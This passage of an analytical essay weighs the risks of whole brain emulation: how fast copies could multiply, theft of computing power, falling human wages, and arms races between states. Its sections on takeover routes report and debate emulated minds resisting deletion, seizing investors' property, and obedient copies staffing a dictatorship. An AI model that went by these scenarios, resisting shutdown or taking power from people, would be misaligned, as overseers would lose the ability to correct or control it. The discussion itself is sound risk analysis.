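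Suppose a laboratory can just afford to run one emulation on the day that computers become fast enough. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same budget will run about 1,000 emulations 20 years later. Now suppose researchers only finish the model after those 20 years. The laboratory can then afford to run 1,000 emulations as soon as the first one works. If sending a copy to another machine takes seven hours, and every machine passes on what it receives, ten rounds of copying produce more than 1,000 emulations in under three days. Running at five times human speed around the clock, they would do the work of 21,000 full-time staff. Society would have 20 years to pass laws and learn how emulations behave if the model were ready when computers first became fast enough, but less than three days if it were finished 20 years later.

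Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 futures to estimate the likely order in which the computing, scanning and neuroscience needed for emulation would be ready. Each simulation randomly chose the level of detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, how the price of computing would change, and how long scanning and neuroscience would take. Computing came last in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. With a different set of historical data on computing, neuroscience came last in 51 per cent of cases and computing in 32 per cent.

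Sandberg also estimated how many emulations $1 million would run when the first one worked. If computing power was the last requirement to be met, the number was never more than one. If scanning or neuroscience came last, it was typically below 1,000, but in a sizeable minority of cases it was in the billions. He was unsure how seriously to take these extremes, and he warned that his inputs were largely guesses. He expected much more warning if computing came last, because researchers would already have emulated smaller animals. A breakthrough in neuroscience could come after years of little apparent progress.

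Brain modelling now looks more likely than computing power to be the last requirement met, since existing machines may already be powerful enough and nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm. But the overhang, meaning the spare computing power available to run emulations, is still small. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that 1 per cent of the world's AI chips could run about 20 emulations at the end of 2026. A breakthrough tomorrow would therefore change little at first, but one in 2048 could be far more disruptive.

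### Whether sooner is safer

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because processors would still be slower and its effects more gradual. This assumes that computers keep improving. Eckersley later acknowledged that the trend towards cheaper computing might end before neuroscientists knew enough to run an emulation. After that, further delay would not add to the overhang of computing power.

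They suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may also be safer. Many scans might then be in storage by the time anyone could run one, so the first emulations would come from people with different skills, loyalties and opinions. If scanning came last, copies of a few people might fill every post. However, nobody is likely to build a large collection soon if the first scan costs $100 billion and each later one costs tens of billions. Scanning first also leaves more time for computers to improve while neuroscientists catch up, so the first emulations might be more varied but arrive more suddenly.

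*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises a different objection to hurrying. Researchers must produce partial emulations before they can produce a whole one, and the partial ones might give dangerous new abilities to people building other kinds of AI. If so, faster research might reduce one overhang while making those other kinds of AI harder to control.

### Stealing computing power

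Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger also depends on how easy it is to steal computing power. If owners can protect it, someone has to be willing to pay for each new copy. If they can't, an emulation or a criminal gang could multiply copies without anyone's consent, and no government could be sure how many copies its rivals were running. Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to be comparatively safe in the first case and more likely to destabilise world politics in the second.

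Security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make the technology safer if the computers that run emulations are secure, but may make it more dangerous if computers are hopelessly insecure. In 2014 they leaned towards the more hopeful view of computer security and tentatively recommended open research and free software.

An emulation that needs 20,000 chips would be hard to run on stolen machines. The chips have to exchange signals constantly, so a thief could not spread the emulation across computers in thousands of homes and offices, and the owner of a data centre would probably notice so much missing capacity. This protection will weaken as each emulation needs fewer chips.

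### Losing income, then influence

Emulations could displace humans without anyone planning it. Hanson (2012) says in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that only "very draconian intervention globally" could stop human wages from falling towards the cost of running a copy. Most people would then have to live on investments, pensions or government payments.

Humans' political influence might shrink along with their wages. Governments listen to citizens partly because citizens pay taxes, serve in the army and can go on strike. Emulations could replace them as taxpayers, soldiers and workers. Companies and ministries that let emulations make decisions would also act faster than those that waited for human approval. If emulations eventually ran the power grid, the tax office and the courts, people who regretted the change might be unable to reverse it without losing services they depended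 on. This would be a takeover even if the emulations in charge had broken no law.

People can live well without being in control. Bryan Caplan objects in Econlib that it is misleading to say emulations would "dominate" this world, since Hanson expects biological humans to live well in it, but they could do so while owning only a small share of it. Suppose humans own everything at the start and spend so much of their income that their wealth doubles only half as often as the economy. After ten doublings the economy is 1,024 times larger and humans are 32 times richer, but they own only about 3 per cent of the world. If the economy doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's more cautious model, this would take 15 years.

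*Superintelligence 18*, a guide to part of Bostrom's book, lists three conditions for humans to live well: they need some investments, they must not lose too much of their property to theft or clever manoeuvring, and their population must not grow too fast. Its author does not think the risks are very large. But many people own almost nothing, so they would depend on other people's generosity from the start.

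Humans would have many chances to interrupt this process while they still owned most of the wealth. They could tax emulations, limit copying, or reserve certain offices for people who had not uploaded. Any country that did so would give up some growth, so the limits would be easier to keep if its main rivals adopted them too. The process also can't begin while an emulation costs thousands of dollars an hour to run.

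### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He calls such a group a superorganism, a term biologists use for ant colonies and beehives. Some members might accept deletion because they believed they would survive in a similar copy, and might see it as no worse than waking up with no memory of the night before. Others might be willing to die millions of times for the group, much as soldiers are willing to die for their country.

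Such a group would have advantages over emulations that each wanted to survive. It could restart rested copies and run large experiments in education without resistance from the copies it deleted. It could also prevent piracy of its improved minds without relying on copyright law, because no member would agree to be copied against the group's interests.

Shulman thinks competition would help superorganisms spread. If wages barely covered the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid other emulations for computers until it made up most of the population. A country could ban such groups, but if economies were doubling every few weeks, it might soon be much weaker than one that allowed them.

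Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but the attacker would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could treat it as routine deletion, build new hardware with the resources it captured and restore the missing members from saved copies.

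The victor could then govern with copies of a single saved mind. Shulman suggests that billions of them could staff the army, the civil service and the police, perhaps with one official for every other resident. Fresh copies would soon replace them, before their opinions could drift. He points out that such a government could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

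Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that shared values are hard to maintain. Cells in a body and members of a small team often cooperate closely, but nations and species cooperate much less, which suggests that maintaining shared values gets harder with scale. Copies that adapt to different jobs diverge, and nobody may know how to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that kept resetting its members to avoid this would innovate less. Hanson also thinks that property, contracts and trade would bring most of the benefits of coordination more easily. He concludes that emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than people do, but not one that covers the whole world.

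A reader of his post replied that members would only have to value the group's orders more than their own lives, not agree about everything. That is a less demanding condition, and human armies sometimes come close to meeting it.

Hanson's point about innovation still implies limits on what resets can achieve. A police officer reset to the same saved state every day would have to work on a year-long investigation from written notes. If the officer kept a year's memories instead, their loyalties might drift. Superorganisms therefore look better suited to guarding buildings or enforcing fixed rules than to outwitting a changing opponent, so they would be most dangerous after someone had already taken power.

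### One ruler with many loyal copies

A person or small group could also try to seize power by using copies as staff. Today a billionaire who leads badly will probably build a bad organisation, however much they spend. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley argued that emulations could remove this limit. An emulation could use extra resources to make more copies with the same goal, so a thousand times the resources might bring a thousand times the capacity. He listed people with dangerous personality traits among those who might gain power this way.

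Would-be dictators now need help from many people who might refuse or inform on them. Suppose a plot requires 300 officials, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that all stay silent is about 5 per cent. If 300 copies of one loyal official held those posts instead, they would probably all make the same choice, and the chance that all stay silent could be close to 99 per cent. The plotters could also test a saved copy in staged versions of the plot before relying on it. Once copies commanded the police and ran essential services, refusal by everyone else would matter much less.

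Hanson doubted that early emulations would be so obedient. He expected companies to choose people for their sanity and earning power, not for extreme loyalty. He also asked, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky). Copies of an ambitious ruler might all want the top job, so the ruler would do better to copy a devoted assistant. A government that controlled its own scanning programme could choose such a person.

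The scheme would also be hard to hide at first. At 20,000 chips each, 300 emulations would need six million chips, about 15 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2026. The plotters would also need robots or human soldiers for physical tasks such as arresting people. A government could overcome these obstacles more easily than a private conspirator could. Shulman expected a government to use national security laws to seize any company's project once it learned that the company could run emulations cheaply. Seizing the project might stop a reckless executive, but it would concentrate the same power in the state.

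A regime like this could consist entirely of uploaded people with human childhoods, friendships and grudges. Their human motives would offer little reassurance, since human dictators have had them too. At the 2019 workshop that Wiley describes, the neuroscientist Randal Koene raised the possibility of one uploaded bad actor becoming "a hegemonic god, of sorts". If the dictator stayed biological and used emulations only as staff, a single human would still decide the course of the world without anyone else having a say.

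### A race between states

States that fear one another might take risks with emulations that they would not take without a rival. Each would know that a rival could gain researchers, weapons designers and officers by copying emulations, so it might skip months of tests, put altered minds to work early, or connect them to military systems before anyone had checked their loyalty. Eckersley also warned that groups of emulations with reason to fear each other might have an incentive to attack first, and that such attacks could escalate in unexpected ways.

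The temptation depends on how much a lead is worth. The table shows how much an economy grows in six months at three rates: today's, the rate in Hanson's more cautious model, and a rate like those in his fastest forecasts.

| Time for the economy to double | Growth during a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 15 years | 2 per cent |
| 18 months | 26 per cent |
| 1 month | 64-fold |

At today's rate of economic growth, a government could spend six months on safety tests without falling far behind an opponent. If the economy doubled every month, the same delay could leave the opponent with 64 times the government's resources. This calculation assumes that the opponent keeps its methods to itself and that the government's resources don't grow during the delay. Trade or espionage would narrow the gap.

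In a 2008 comment thread, Shulman argued that states able to disarm all their rivals safely would tend to do so, and that a race to develop emulations could be stable only with treaties backed by inspections or trust in the leader. Hanson replied that firms and nations would adopt emulations for profit, like most other inventions that lower costs, and that they were "nothing like nukes, which are only good for war". He also warned that a government could start a war by assuming everyone else was preparing for one.

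The economist James Miller sided with Shulman. He compared the world to an island where ten people share a limited supply of food and live only as long as it lasts. Each might live longer by killing the others. He argued that war is rare today mostly because attackers don't gain from it, and that a new technology could change that. The comparison leaves out anything the islanders might produce together, and such joint production is the main reason Hanson expects peace.

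Hanson's reply is more convincing if growth is slow. With a doubling time of several years, a country that fell behind could copy the leader's methods before the gap became decisive. His own fastest growth figures support Shulman's argument more than his own. A sudden breakthrough in modelling would make matters worse, because governments would have no time to negotiate. Scanning might give them some warning, since a country could hardly hide thousands of microscopes for ten years.

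Shulman suggests that superorganisms could help enforce a treaty. Rival states could send joint inspection teams, made up of copies loyal to each side, into one another's territory. The teams would be allowed to send only short, public messages, and resetting them to their saved states would keep them from carrying military secrets home. Enough such agreements could produce a "singleton", a world order with a single authority at the top. This could end the race, but it would also complete the takeover if the ruling copies excluded everyone else from that authority.

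### Whether the law would protect slower humans

Hanson responds to the fear that emulations would exterminate humans by arguing that humans could live like retirees in a world run by emulations. Rich societies already support many retirees. We could kill them and take their belongings, Hanson says, but we don't, partly because doing so would threaten the institutions that everyone else relies on. Emulations would need property and contracts to deal with one another, so they would have a reason to respect human property too.

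In a chapter called "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman argues that this legal order would be hard to maintain. His example works like this:

1. Google runs millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, who specialise in one programming language. They earn just enough to pay for their hardware.
2. A new language replaces it. Investors train copies of another programmer, Bob, who can do the work more cheaply.
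3. The Alices can no longer pay their rent, and the law allows Google to delete them all.
4. Other groups of emulations know that the same thing could soon happen to them, so they have a reason to help the Alices resist.

Almost the whole population would be poor, and most would expect the same law to kill them eventually. A small class of investors, including many slower humans, would own the wealth. Shulman thinks political power often depends more on numbers, ability and access to weapons than on legal ownership. He therefore expects the emulations to seize the investors' property unless something makes them reliably obedient. But if they can be made obedient, he adds, someone could use them to take over the world.

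Hanson replies that emulations could agree to the terms of their lives before anyone created them, including that their lives would end when they could no longer pay. He says farmers have long faced starvation when their land produced too little, yet they have not abandoned property rights altogether. In his 2012 talk, he suggests that unwanted emulations could be retired instead of ended, running at a thousandth of their former speed for very little money. But a slow emulation still needs almost as much memory as a fast one, so retirement would be cheap only if engineers could move the emulation to much cheaper storage.

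*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, describes resistance to deletion as a potentially huge source of conflict. But it points out that copies created for a brief task would have only the energy and computing time the task required, leaving them little opportunity to organise a rebellion. The Alices would have a better chance because they would have worked together for much longer.

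Hanson is right only if emulations believe that taking human property would endanger their own, and no group of them is strong enough to ignore the law. The comparison with retirees gives only limited support for this, because workers expect to retire and often love people who already have, whereas no emulation expects to become a biological human. Governments have also confiscated property from aristocrats, foreigners and minorities while continuing to protect everyone else's. And to give humans thirty years of peace, emulations running at five times human speed would have to keep obeying the law for 150 of their own years.

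For Shulman to be right, the Alices must resist before Google pauses them, find allies who trust them, and regard deletion as murder even though they accepted it in advance. Employers would try to choose people who didn't feel that way. His warning about obedient emulations is weaker if control is divided. Thousands of companies that can each pause their own workers don't form a world government, unless one of them gains control of most of the computers.

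Whether a takeover follows therefore depends largely on who can switch the machines off. As long as many separate owners can do so, property law is enforceable. If emulations come to run the data centres, the power stations and the police, humans will have to rely on the emulations' goodwill or on conflicts among them.

### Giving emulations their freedom

Humans might also hand over power because they came to believe that withholding it was wrong. An uploaded citizen would remember voting, earning a salary and owning a house, and would probably ask to continue. Friends and relatives might support the request. If enough voters saw emulations as people, then regardless of what philosophers had concluded about their consciousness, keeping them as property would look like slavery.

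Hanson argues in *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, that the controls many people want over digital minds look "a lot like slavery", and that humans let their own children grow up to change the culture. He expects free digital minds to develop new cultures that would quickly dominate the world. He welcomes this because he thinks today's dominant culture is drifting towards decline and that competition would correct it. He can't understand why anyone expects such minds to exterminate biological humans.

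One reader objected that a highly competitive culture would have every reason to take resources from weaker neighbours. Hanson's confidence rests mainly on the institutions described above, but those would change along with the culture. He himself says that humans could not count on emulations to keep their original values.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses minds that might have far stronger claims to resources and influence than any human. One difficulty is that people could mass-produce them. If everyone has an equal claim to help, a million copies together have a million times the claim of one person. Similarly, if each copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies could win an election. The 4 million emulations at the top of the earlier range for 2048 could outvote the people of a small country, but not a large one.

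A government could instead give one vote to each scanned person and divide it among that person's copies. That would stop anyone from winning an election by buying computers to run more copies, but copies that had lived apart for decades might reasonably object to sharing a vote. Emulations could also govern their own territories while humans kept control elsewhere, but the borders would hold only as long as the stronger side was willing to respect them.

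Voluntary reform has an advantage over the other routes, since voters can debate it openly and introduce it in stages. It becomes a takeover only if humans give away so much power that they can no longer reverse the reforms. A cautious government might first protect emulations from cruelty and deletion, and decide later whether to let them vote. Even these protections would affect human control, because officials could no longer delete a dangerous emulation and someone would have to keep paying for the computers that stored it.

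## Emulation compared with other AI

Hanson's economy of copies and Shulman's superorganisms could arise only if emulations were, for a while, the most capable minds anyone could run. Eth notes that Hanson's forecast assumes this. For the forecast to hold, emulation has to arrive, become cheaper than human labour and remake the economy before anyone builds another kind of human-level AI, even with emulated researchers working on that AI. Most people who write about emulation now expect the other kind of AI to come first.

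### Which arrives first

AI models already do much of the work of building their successors. Emulation is nowhere near this. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, names BAAIWorm, a simulated worm that cannot learn, as the most advanced simulation of a whole animal. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that a working model of a small animal's brain may be only a few years away, and that people alive today might see a human one.

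The memo's author expects general AI, which could do almost any mental work a person can, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Most forecasts put human emulation in the 2040s or later. Bradley and Saad take emulations seriously as a moral problem but acknowledge that discussing them can seem out of touch while deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, dominates AI research.

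Funding explains part of the gap between emulation and other AI. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, while the memo puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions, a difference of roughly 10,000 times. AI developers can also keep any design that works, whereas someone copying a brain has to find the design that brain actually uses. And AI developers can test many changes within hours, while emulation researchers have to wait for tissue to grow, stain or swell.

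### If general AI came tomorrow

General AI could take over the programming, the proofreading and the planning of experiments. It could not make neurons mature much faster. The memo estimates how long a human emulation would take if general AI already existed:

| Stage | What takes the time | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons and synapses change | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature, and researchers need two to four batches | 3 to 12 |
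| Testing on mice | Each attempt means scanning a brain, running the model and comparing its behaviour | 2 to 4 |
| Scanning a human brain | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks | 2 to 4 |

The stages mostly have to follow one another, because nobody should destroy a volunteer's brain before the method works on a mouse. Together they take 7 to 20 months. According to the memo, about six months might be possible if simulations replaced most experiments, everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment, but the work could easily take more than a year. A three-month scan would need about 64,000 fast microscopes, four times as many as a one-year scan, and nobody makes them in such numbers.

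AI could shorten the first stage by simulating the molecules in a synapse instead of growing neurons. With current algorithms, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a laboratory one, though better algorithms might lower that cost.

Even a year seems short for testing. A few months with emulated mice would reveal gross failures, but not whether a copied person would still have the same character after ten years of learning. A careful team might also want to test emulated monkeys before people. Meanwhile, other AI would keep improving, so the first emulated person would probably start work alongside systems much better than those that helped build the emulation.

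### What the same chips could do instead

The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once, according to the memo, which assumes 8 to 16 chips per copy. If future models need 100 chips per copy, the number falls to 200.

An emulation running at five times human speed around the clock would do the work of about 21 people. If the same chips ran 1,250 copies of an AI model instead, each copy would have to do a sixtieth of one person's work to match the emulation, or about a tenth if the chips ran 200 copies of a larger model.

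The gap is even wider for a single task. A model writes a 2,000-word document in about 3,000 tokens (word fragments), which costs 3 to 9 cents at the prices the memo gives. If a person would need five hours to write it, the emulation would take one hour of clock time and cost $40,000. The model's document might be worse, but even if the model wrote a hundred times as much while working out what to say, the cost would stay below $10.

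Cheaper chips would not close this gap, because they would make both kinds of mind cheaper. A better hope is distillation, in which engineers train a smaller neural network to reproduce what a larger system does. Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed for the brain's tasks is far below what a detailed brain model requires, which suggests a smaller network may be able to do them. The memo's author guesses that engineers could distil a few seconds of a person's behaviour fairly cheaply, but is much less confident about distilling how someone's beliefs and memories develop over years. The smaller network might need examples from years of the emulation's life, and at $8,000 per hour of experience, one year would cost about $70 million.

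Distillation might also remove the reason for wanting an emulation. The smaller network would only be a simulation, so it could fail in unfamiliar situations, as the model trained on a diary does.

Emulations are therefore unlikely to be the minds that push down human wages or outpace human researchers. At the 2019 workshop Wiley describes, Tallinn doubted that emulation could help people keep up with AI and said that little could have been done to keep horses competitive with cars. Emulations would matter only if someone needed a human mind in particular.

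### Whether emulations would inherit human values

The main reason to emulate a human mind rather than build another kind of AI is that nobody knows how to give an AI human values reliably. Its makers would have to specify fairness or happiness in terms it could use, or find training that instils them. Eth argues that a faithful emulation would have such values from the start. He also thinks mistakes with emulations would be less dangerous, because seven billion minds of human ability already existed when he wrote and none had taken over the world. The brain's messy design would also slow any attempt at self-improvement, giving people more time to stop an emulation that turned out badly.

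Eth compares AI built from scratch, AI loosely modelled on the brain, and emulation. He expects the second to be the least safe. It would be messier than AI built from scratch, and so harder to give chosen values, but it would lack the compassion that an emulation inherits. He therefore expects safety to fall at first as AI becomes more like the human brain, then rise steeply as it becomes a very close copy.

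According to MIT's McGovern Institute, there is no scientific consensus on how closely an emulation must match the brain. Eth says the brain tolerates small disturbances, but the memo's author points out that antidepressants alter emotional processing, sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory, and changing one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. Slightly wrong rules for learning might have similar effects, and the memo's author thinks uploading could well produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane".

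Both may be right about different parts of the problem. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment signalling is robust. The effects of drugs and genes show that learning and mood are more delicate. If so, an emulation would be most trustworthy soon after it started running, and its owner could keep restarting it from the original scan.

Copies that stay faithful only briefly might be of little use, though. In the discussion under his 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes loose guesses about how long copies would have to stay faithful for a large team of them, handing work to one another, to protect the world from dangerous AI. He is very doubtful about two minutes and still doubtful about 30. Five to ten hours begins to look plausible to him, and he thinks a month would probably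 be enough. However, a month is long enough for errors in learning to matter.

Researchers could also study an emulation to learn about human values and use what they learned to design other AI. The memo's author replies that language models already contain a rich picture of human values, and that living people will answer questions without having their brains sliced up. This is a good answer if designers only lack information, but a weaker one if they don't know how to make a machine care, since a model can describe kindness accurately without being kind. An emulation would help with that problem only if researchers could find what makes it care among its 170 trillion synapses.

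### Copying people one trusts

Another proposal is to upload a few careful researchers and let their copies work on AI safety. Salamon, presenting joint work with Shulman, gives the example of an arms race. The United States developed the nuclear bomb about four years before the next country. If a country with a similar lead in emulation ran its uploaded researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures.

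At the speed-up of five that present chips might allow, those four years become 20. A team of 50 would cost about $70 billion over that time. That is a huge amount for 50 researchers, but AI companies already spend more on AI each year, so a government with no other way to get trustworthy work might pay it.

Cost therefore matters less than whether people can trust the alternatives. Thousands of copies of an AI model would do far more safety research than 50 emulations, but their cheaper work is a substitute only if they can do it honestly. The memo expresses doubt that emulations would deserve more trust than language models, which are easier to examine, and that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in circumstances no person has faced. It favors relying on living humans with AI tools, which avoids the problem of copying but not the problem of speed.

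Timing is a bigger difficulty, because safety researchers are most useful before dangerous AI exists. On the memo's schedule, emulated researchers would arrive at least several months after general AI, and probably a year or more. In Salamon and Shulman's example, the leader reaches emulation first, but Salamon said she was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first.

### A bridge to safer AI

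Even if emulation came first, it would not be the last dangerous change, because emulated researchers could build AI more powerful than themselves. Bostrom saw this as a reason to prefer going straight to AI, which would mean one risky transition instead of two. Eth replies that the transition to AI would be safer if emulations managed it, because many of them would probably be cleverer, faster and better prepared than living humans.

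The disagreement comes down to three probabilities. Let a be the chance of disaster if living humans develop powerful AI by themselves, e the chance of disaster from introducing emulations, and b the chance of disaster when emulations later help to develop AI. Emulation first is safer if:

(1 − e) × (1 − b) > 1 − a

If a is 20 per cent and e is 5 per cent, b has to be below about 16 per cent. Emulations would have to cut the danger from AI by about a fifth just to offset the danger they brought themselves. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, but the formula shows that Eth's argument can hold even if emulation carries some risk, as long as it reduces the later danger from AI by enough.

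Salamon adds that emulation might help because an emulation that ran faster whenever computers did would see no improvement in computers from its own point of view. Its team would therefore have more time to think about each generation of AI before the next one arrived. Eth also suggests that fast emulations could give an AI much more feedback about human preferences than living people can.

If general AI comes first, living humans would face the risk before any emulation existed to reduce it. Salamon mentions one way around this, in which a partly controlled AI builds emulations that then supervise the design of more advanced AI. People would have to trust the first AI with the scans and the software, and developers would have to hold off on improving it until the emulations were ready.

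The most ambitious version is to make an emulation gradually more intelligent until it is superhuman but still cares about people. The memo's author thinks this would be harder than improving other AI, since small chemical changes can alter personality and large gains in intelligence would require far bigger changes. At the workshop Wiley describes, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI. This plan, too, works only if everyone else refrains from improving AI that is easier to improve.

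### How partial emulations could feed AI development

Salamon listed the main requirements for emulation as hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and noted that progress in each would also speed up brain-like AI. Benson-Tilsen builds this worry into a case against trying. He agrees that a true human emulation would be very helpful. His objection is to what researchers would have to make on the way:

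1. Researchers will not jump from nothing to a whole person. They will first make partial emulations, which reproduce some of the brain's mechanisms.
2. If the project is getting anywhere, some of those mechanisms will be ones that make human brains so capable, such as the way neurons learn.
3. AI developers can use such mechanisms without reproducing the rest of a person, and they are better placed to exploit them than the emulation researchers are.
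4. Emulation research therefore makes powerful AI arrive sooner, and does good only if it reaches the end.

He thinks solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would leave the world worse off. A partial emulation doesn't have to talk or even think, and could be a very accurate long-term model of one neuron. Or a team might emulate a mouse as a harmless test, and an AI company could then build a much larger version of the mouse's cortex and train it for a different task.

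A secret project might avoid this, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that such a large project could stay secret for so many years. He also rejects the idea that a team could copy a brain without learning anything about how it works, because the team would need small models to test its methods, and anyone able to copy a whole brain could copy part of one.

Machine learning makes the problem worse. Where measurements are missing, a team can train the model to fill the gaps, as Lappalainen's group did when it trained a model of the fly's visual system to detect motion. That is harmless in a model of a fly, but how well a model performs is easier to score than whether it works as a human brain does, so training a model of a person would favour whatever made it perform well. Benson-Tilsen imagines a copy that resembles the original for 30 seconds, then grows gradually stranger as its artificial learning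 rules take over. Such a machine would be near the bottom of Eth's curve.

Eth saw the danger of producing brain-like AI by mistake, and recommended research that would help emulation more than brain-like AI. He suggested tiny probes that could record chemical activity inside a living brain, since emulation needs that detail and brain-like AI might not. But a probe that showed how synapses learn would be just as useful to an AI company.

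History gives this argument little support so far. An appendix to the memo sorts major advances in deep learning by how much they drew on neuroscience, and finds that only two drew on it heavily, the original idea of a neural network and a 1989 design for recognising images. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, took nothing from it. Benson-Tilsen accepts that little has carried over, and says this is because neuroscience has not yet advanced far enough. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test before it is too late. He does have evidence that people want to try. A company called Flourish has $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists says it hopes to discover "the core algorithm" of the brain.

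At the 2019 workshop, Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation might reveal little of use to AI, because it depends more on reproducing what individual neurons do than on understanding the brain's algorithms. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay objected that leaks hardly matter when AI companies are advancing so quickly without them. Benson-Tilsen answered that the plan to use emulations against dangerous AI assumes that a brain can do something important that AI cannot. If it can, that ability will exist in a computer before the emulation is finished, and someone can steal it. Otherwise there is nothing to steal, but also much less reason to build an emulation. This reply is hard to rebut, though as AI improves, brains become less likely to have such an ability, which reduces both the danger of theft and the benefit of emulation.

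### Whether brain maps are safer than emulations

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, defends one part of the research, brain mapping. He wants better brain maps now, although he hopes people will work out how the cortex learns later rather than sooner, because that knowledge could produce powerful AI.

He explains why in the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's essay. In his view, the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, while human drives such as compassion come from a few thousand small groups of neurons elsewhere, each with its own job. Learning how those groups work might help designers make an AI that cares about people, but they don't need that knowledge to make an AI capable. Laboratories describe about ten groups a year, so 3,000 would take 300 years at that pace. A connectome would show which ones to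 study first.

Byrnes expects a map to reveal much less about learning. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and a map shows the brain at one moment rather than how it changes. He also thinks that copying a brain without understanding it is impractical. He notes that a modern computer could not simulate every transistor of the 1972 video game Pong in real time.

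Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen disagree less than their titles suggest. Byrnes accepts that a project aiming at true human emulation would probably do harm, and Benson-Tilsen says that his argument is not mainly about projects that only make maps. For Benson-Tilsen, emulation research includes anything that helps a computer reproduce the structure that makes humans intelligent. By contrast, the minimal emulation defined by Zanichelli and colleagues must include at least 95 per cent of the neurons and an accurate map of the synapses, but it does not have to learn. A team could meet that standard without discovering the rules that Benson-Tilsen most fears. He would reply that a copy accurate for only a minute is about as useful as a language model, which people already have.

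Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen disagree over what risks are worth taking. Byrnes would accept a small chance of speeding up AI in return for knowledge that is likely to make it safer. Benson-Tilsen distrusts such tradeoffs because he thinks AI safety researchers have made them before and mostly sped up AI. Byrnes answers that past mistakes are a reason to examine each proposal carefully, not to reject them all.

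### How much $100 million would change

The memo puts a number on the harm from funding emulation research before general AI exists. Its appendix, which the author produced with the help of Claude, assumes that neuroscience contributes 3 per cent of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

By the memo's estimate, the money would bring powerful AI forward by about a day, with a range from a few hours to four days. This is an average, and Benson-Tilsen is worried about the rare project that succeeds. If $100 million had one chance in 1,000 of uncovering something that brought AI forward by five years, the average speedup would be only 1.8 days. The memo's estimate is therefore compatible with his argument, but it suggests a modest grant does little harm unless the project is unusually promising.

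The same money would not do much good either. The memo estimates it would shorten the wait for emulation after general AI by only 0.3 months, or about nine days, because AI would quickly redo most of the earlier work. Some of the research could still be worth funding for other reasons. Schons hopes scientists will try some mental health experiments on emulations before running them on living subjects. A commenter on *Digital people could make AI safer* expects the neuroscience to be useful sooner for linking brains to computers.

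### What would make emulation important again

Advocates and critics largely agree that emulation needs a lasting halt to other AI to give it time to catch up. A supporter of emulation who debated with Benson-Tilsen put the chance that it could compete with AI companies in a free market below 5 per cent, and wanted governments to ban research on general AI and then fund emulation.

The memo gives a 10 per cent chance that emulations could make the world safer in a way that nothing cheaper could, and a 10 per cent chance that, in that case, countries would manage to agree on a halt. Together that is 1 per cent. Even then, faster research helps only if the halt would otherwise collapse just before the first emulation was ready. If it has the same chance h of collapsing every month, emulation takes T months, and the money saves Δ months, the chance that those months make the difference is roughly:

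Δ × h × e^(−hT)

With T at 12 and Δ at 0.3, this peaks at 0.9 per cent, when halts last a year on average. The memo uses 0.3 per cent. If emulations arriving in time cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points, $100 million would reduce the overall risk by about three in a million. All these inputs are guesses, and someone who thought a halt was likely could get a much higher figure.

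The twelve-month figure also depends on general AI existing and helping with the work. If governments stopped AI before then, researchers would face something like Schons's timetable of more than 20 years. If a halt had the same chance of collapsing each year and lasted ten years on average, it would have about a one-in-seven chance of lasting 20 years.

Benson-Tilsen thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay general AI considerably. Unusually, he also thinks general AI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away. But he would not spend the extra time on emulation, because he regards it as AI research that would keep producing ideas that weakened a halt on general AI. He would rather look for ways to make humans more intelligent. Byrnes considers a halt that broad extraordinarily unlikely, since governments would have to stop basic research worldwide, including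 work that needs little more than a laptop.

A successful halt would also revive the danger of a takeover by emulations, because they would again be the most capable minds anyone could run. If the halt stopped AI research but let chips keep improving, the computers of 2048 could run between 90,000 and 4 million emulations under the earlier assumptions, with no other AI competing for computing power. To prevent emulations from arriving so suddenly, governments would have to limit chips as well.
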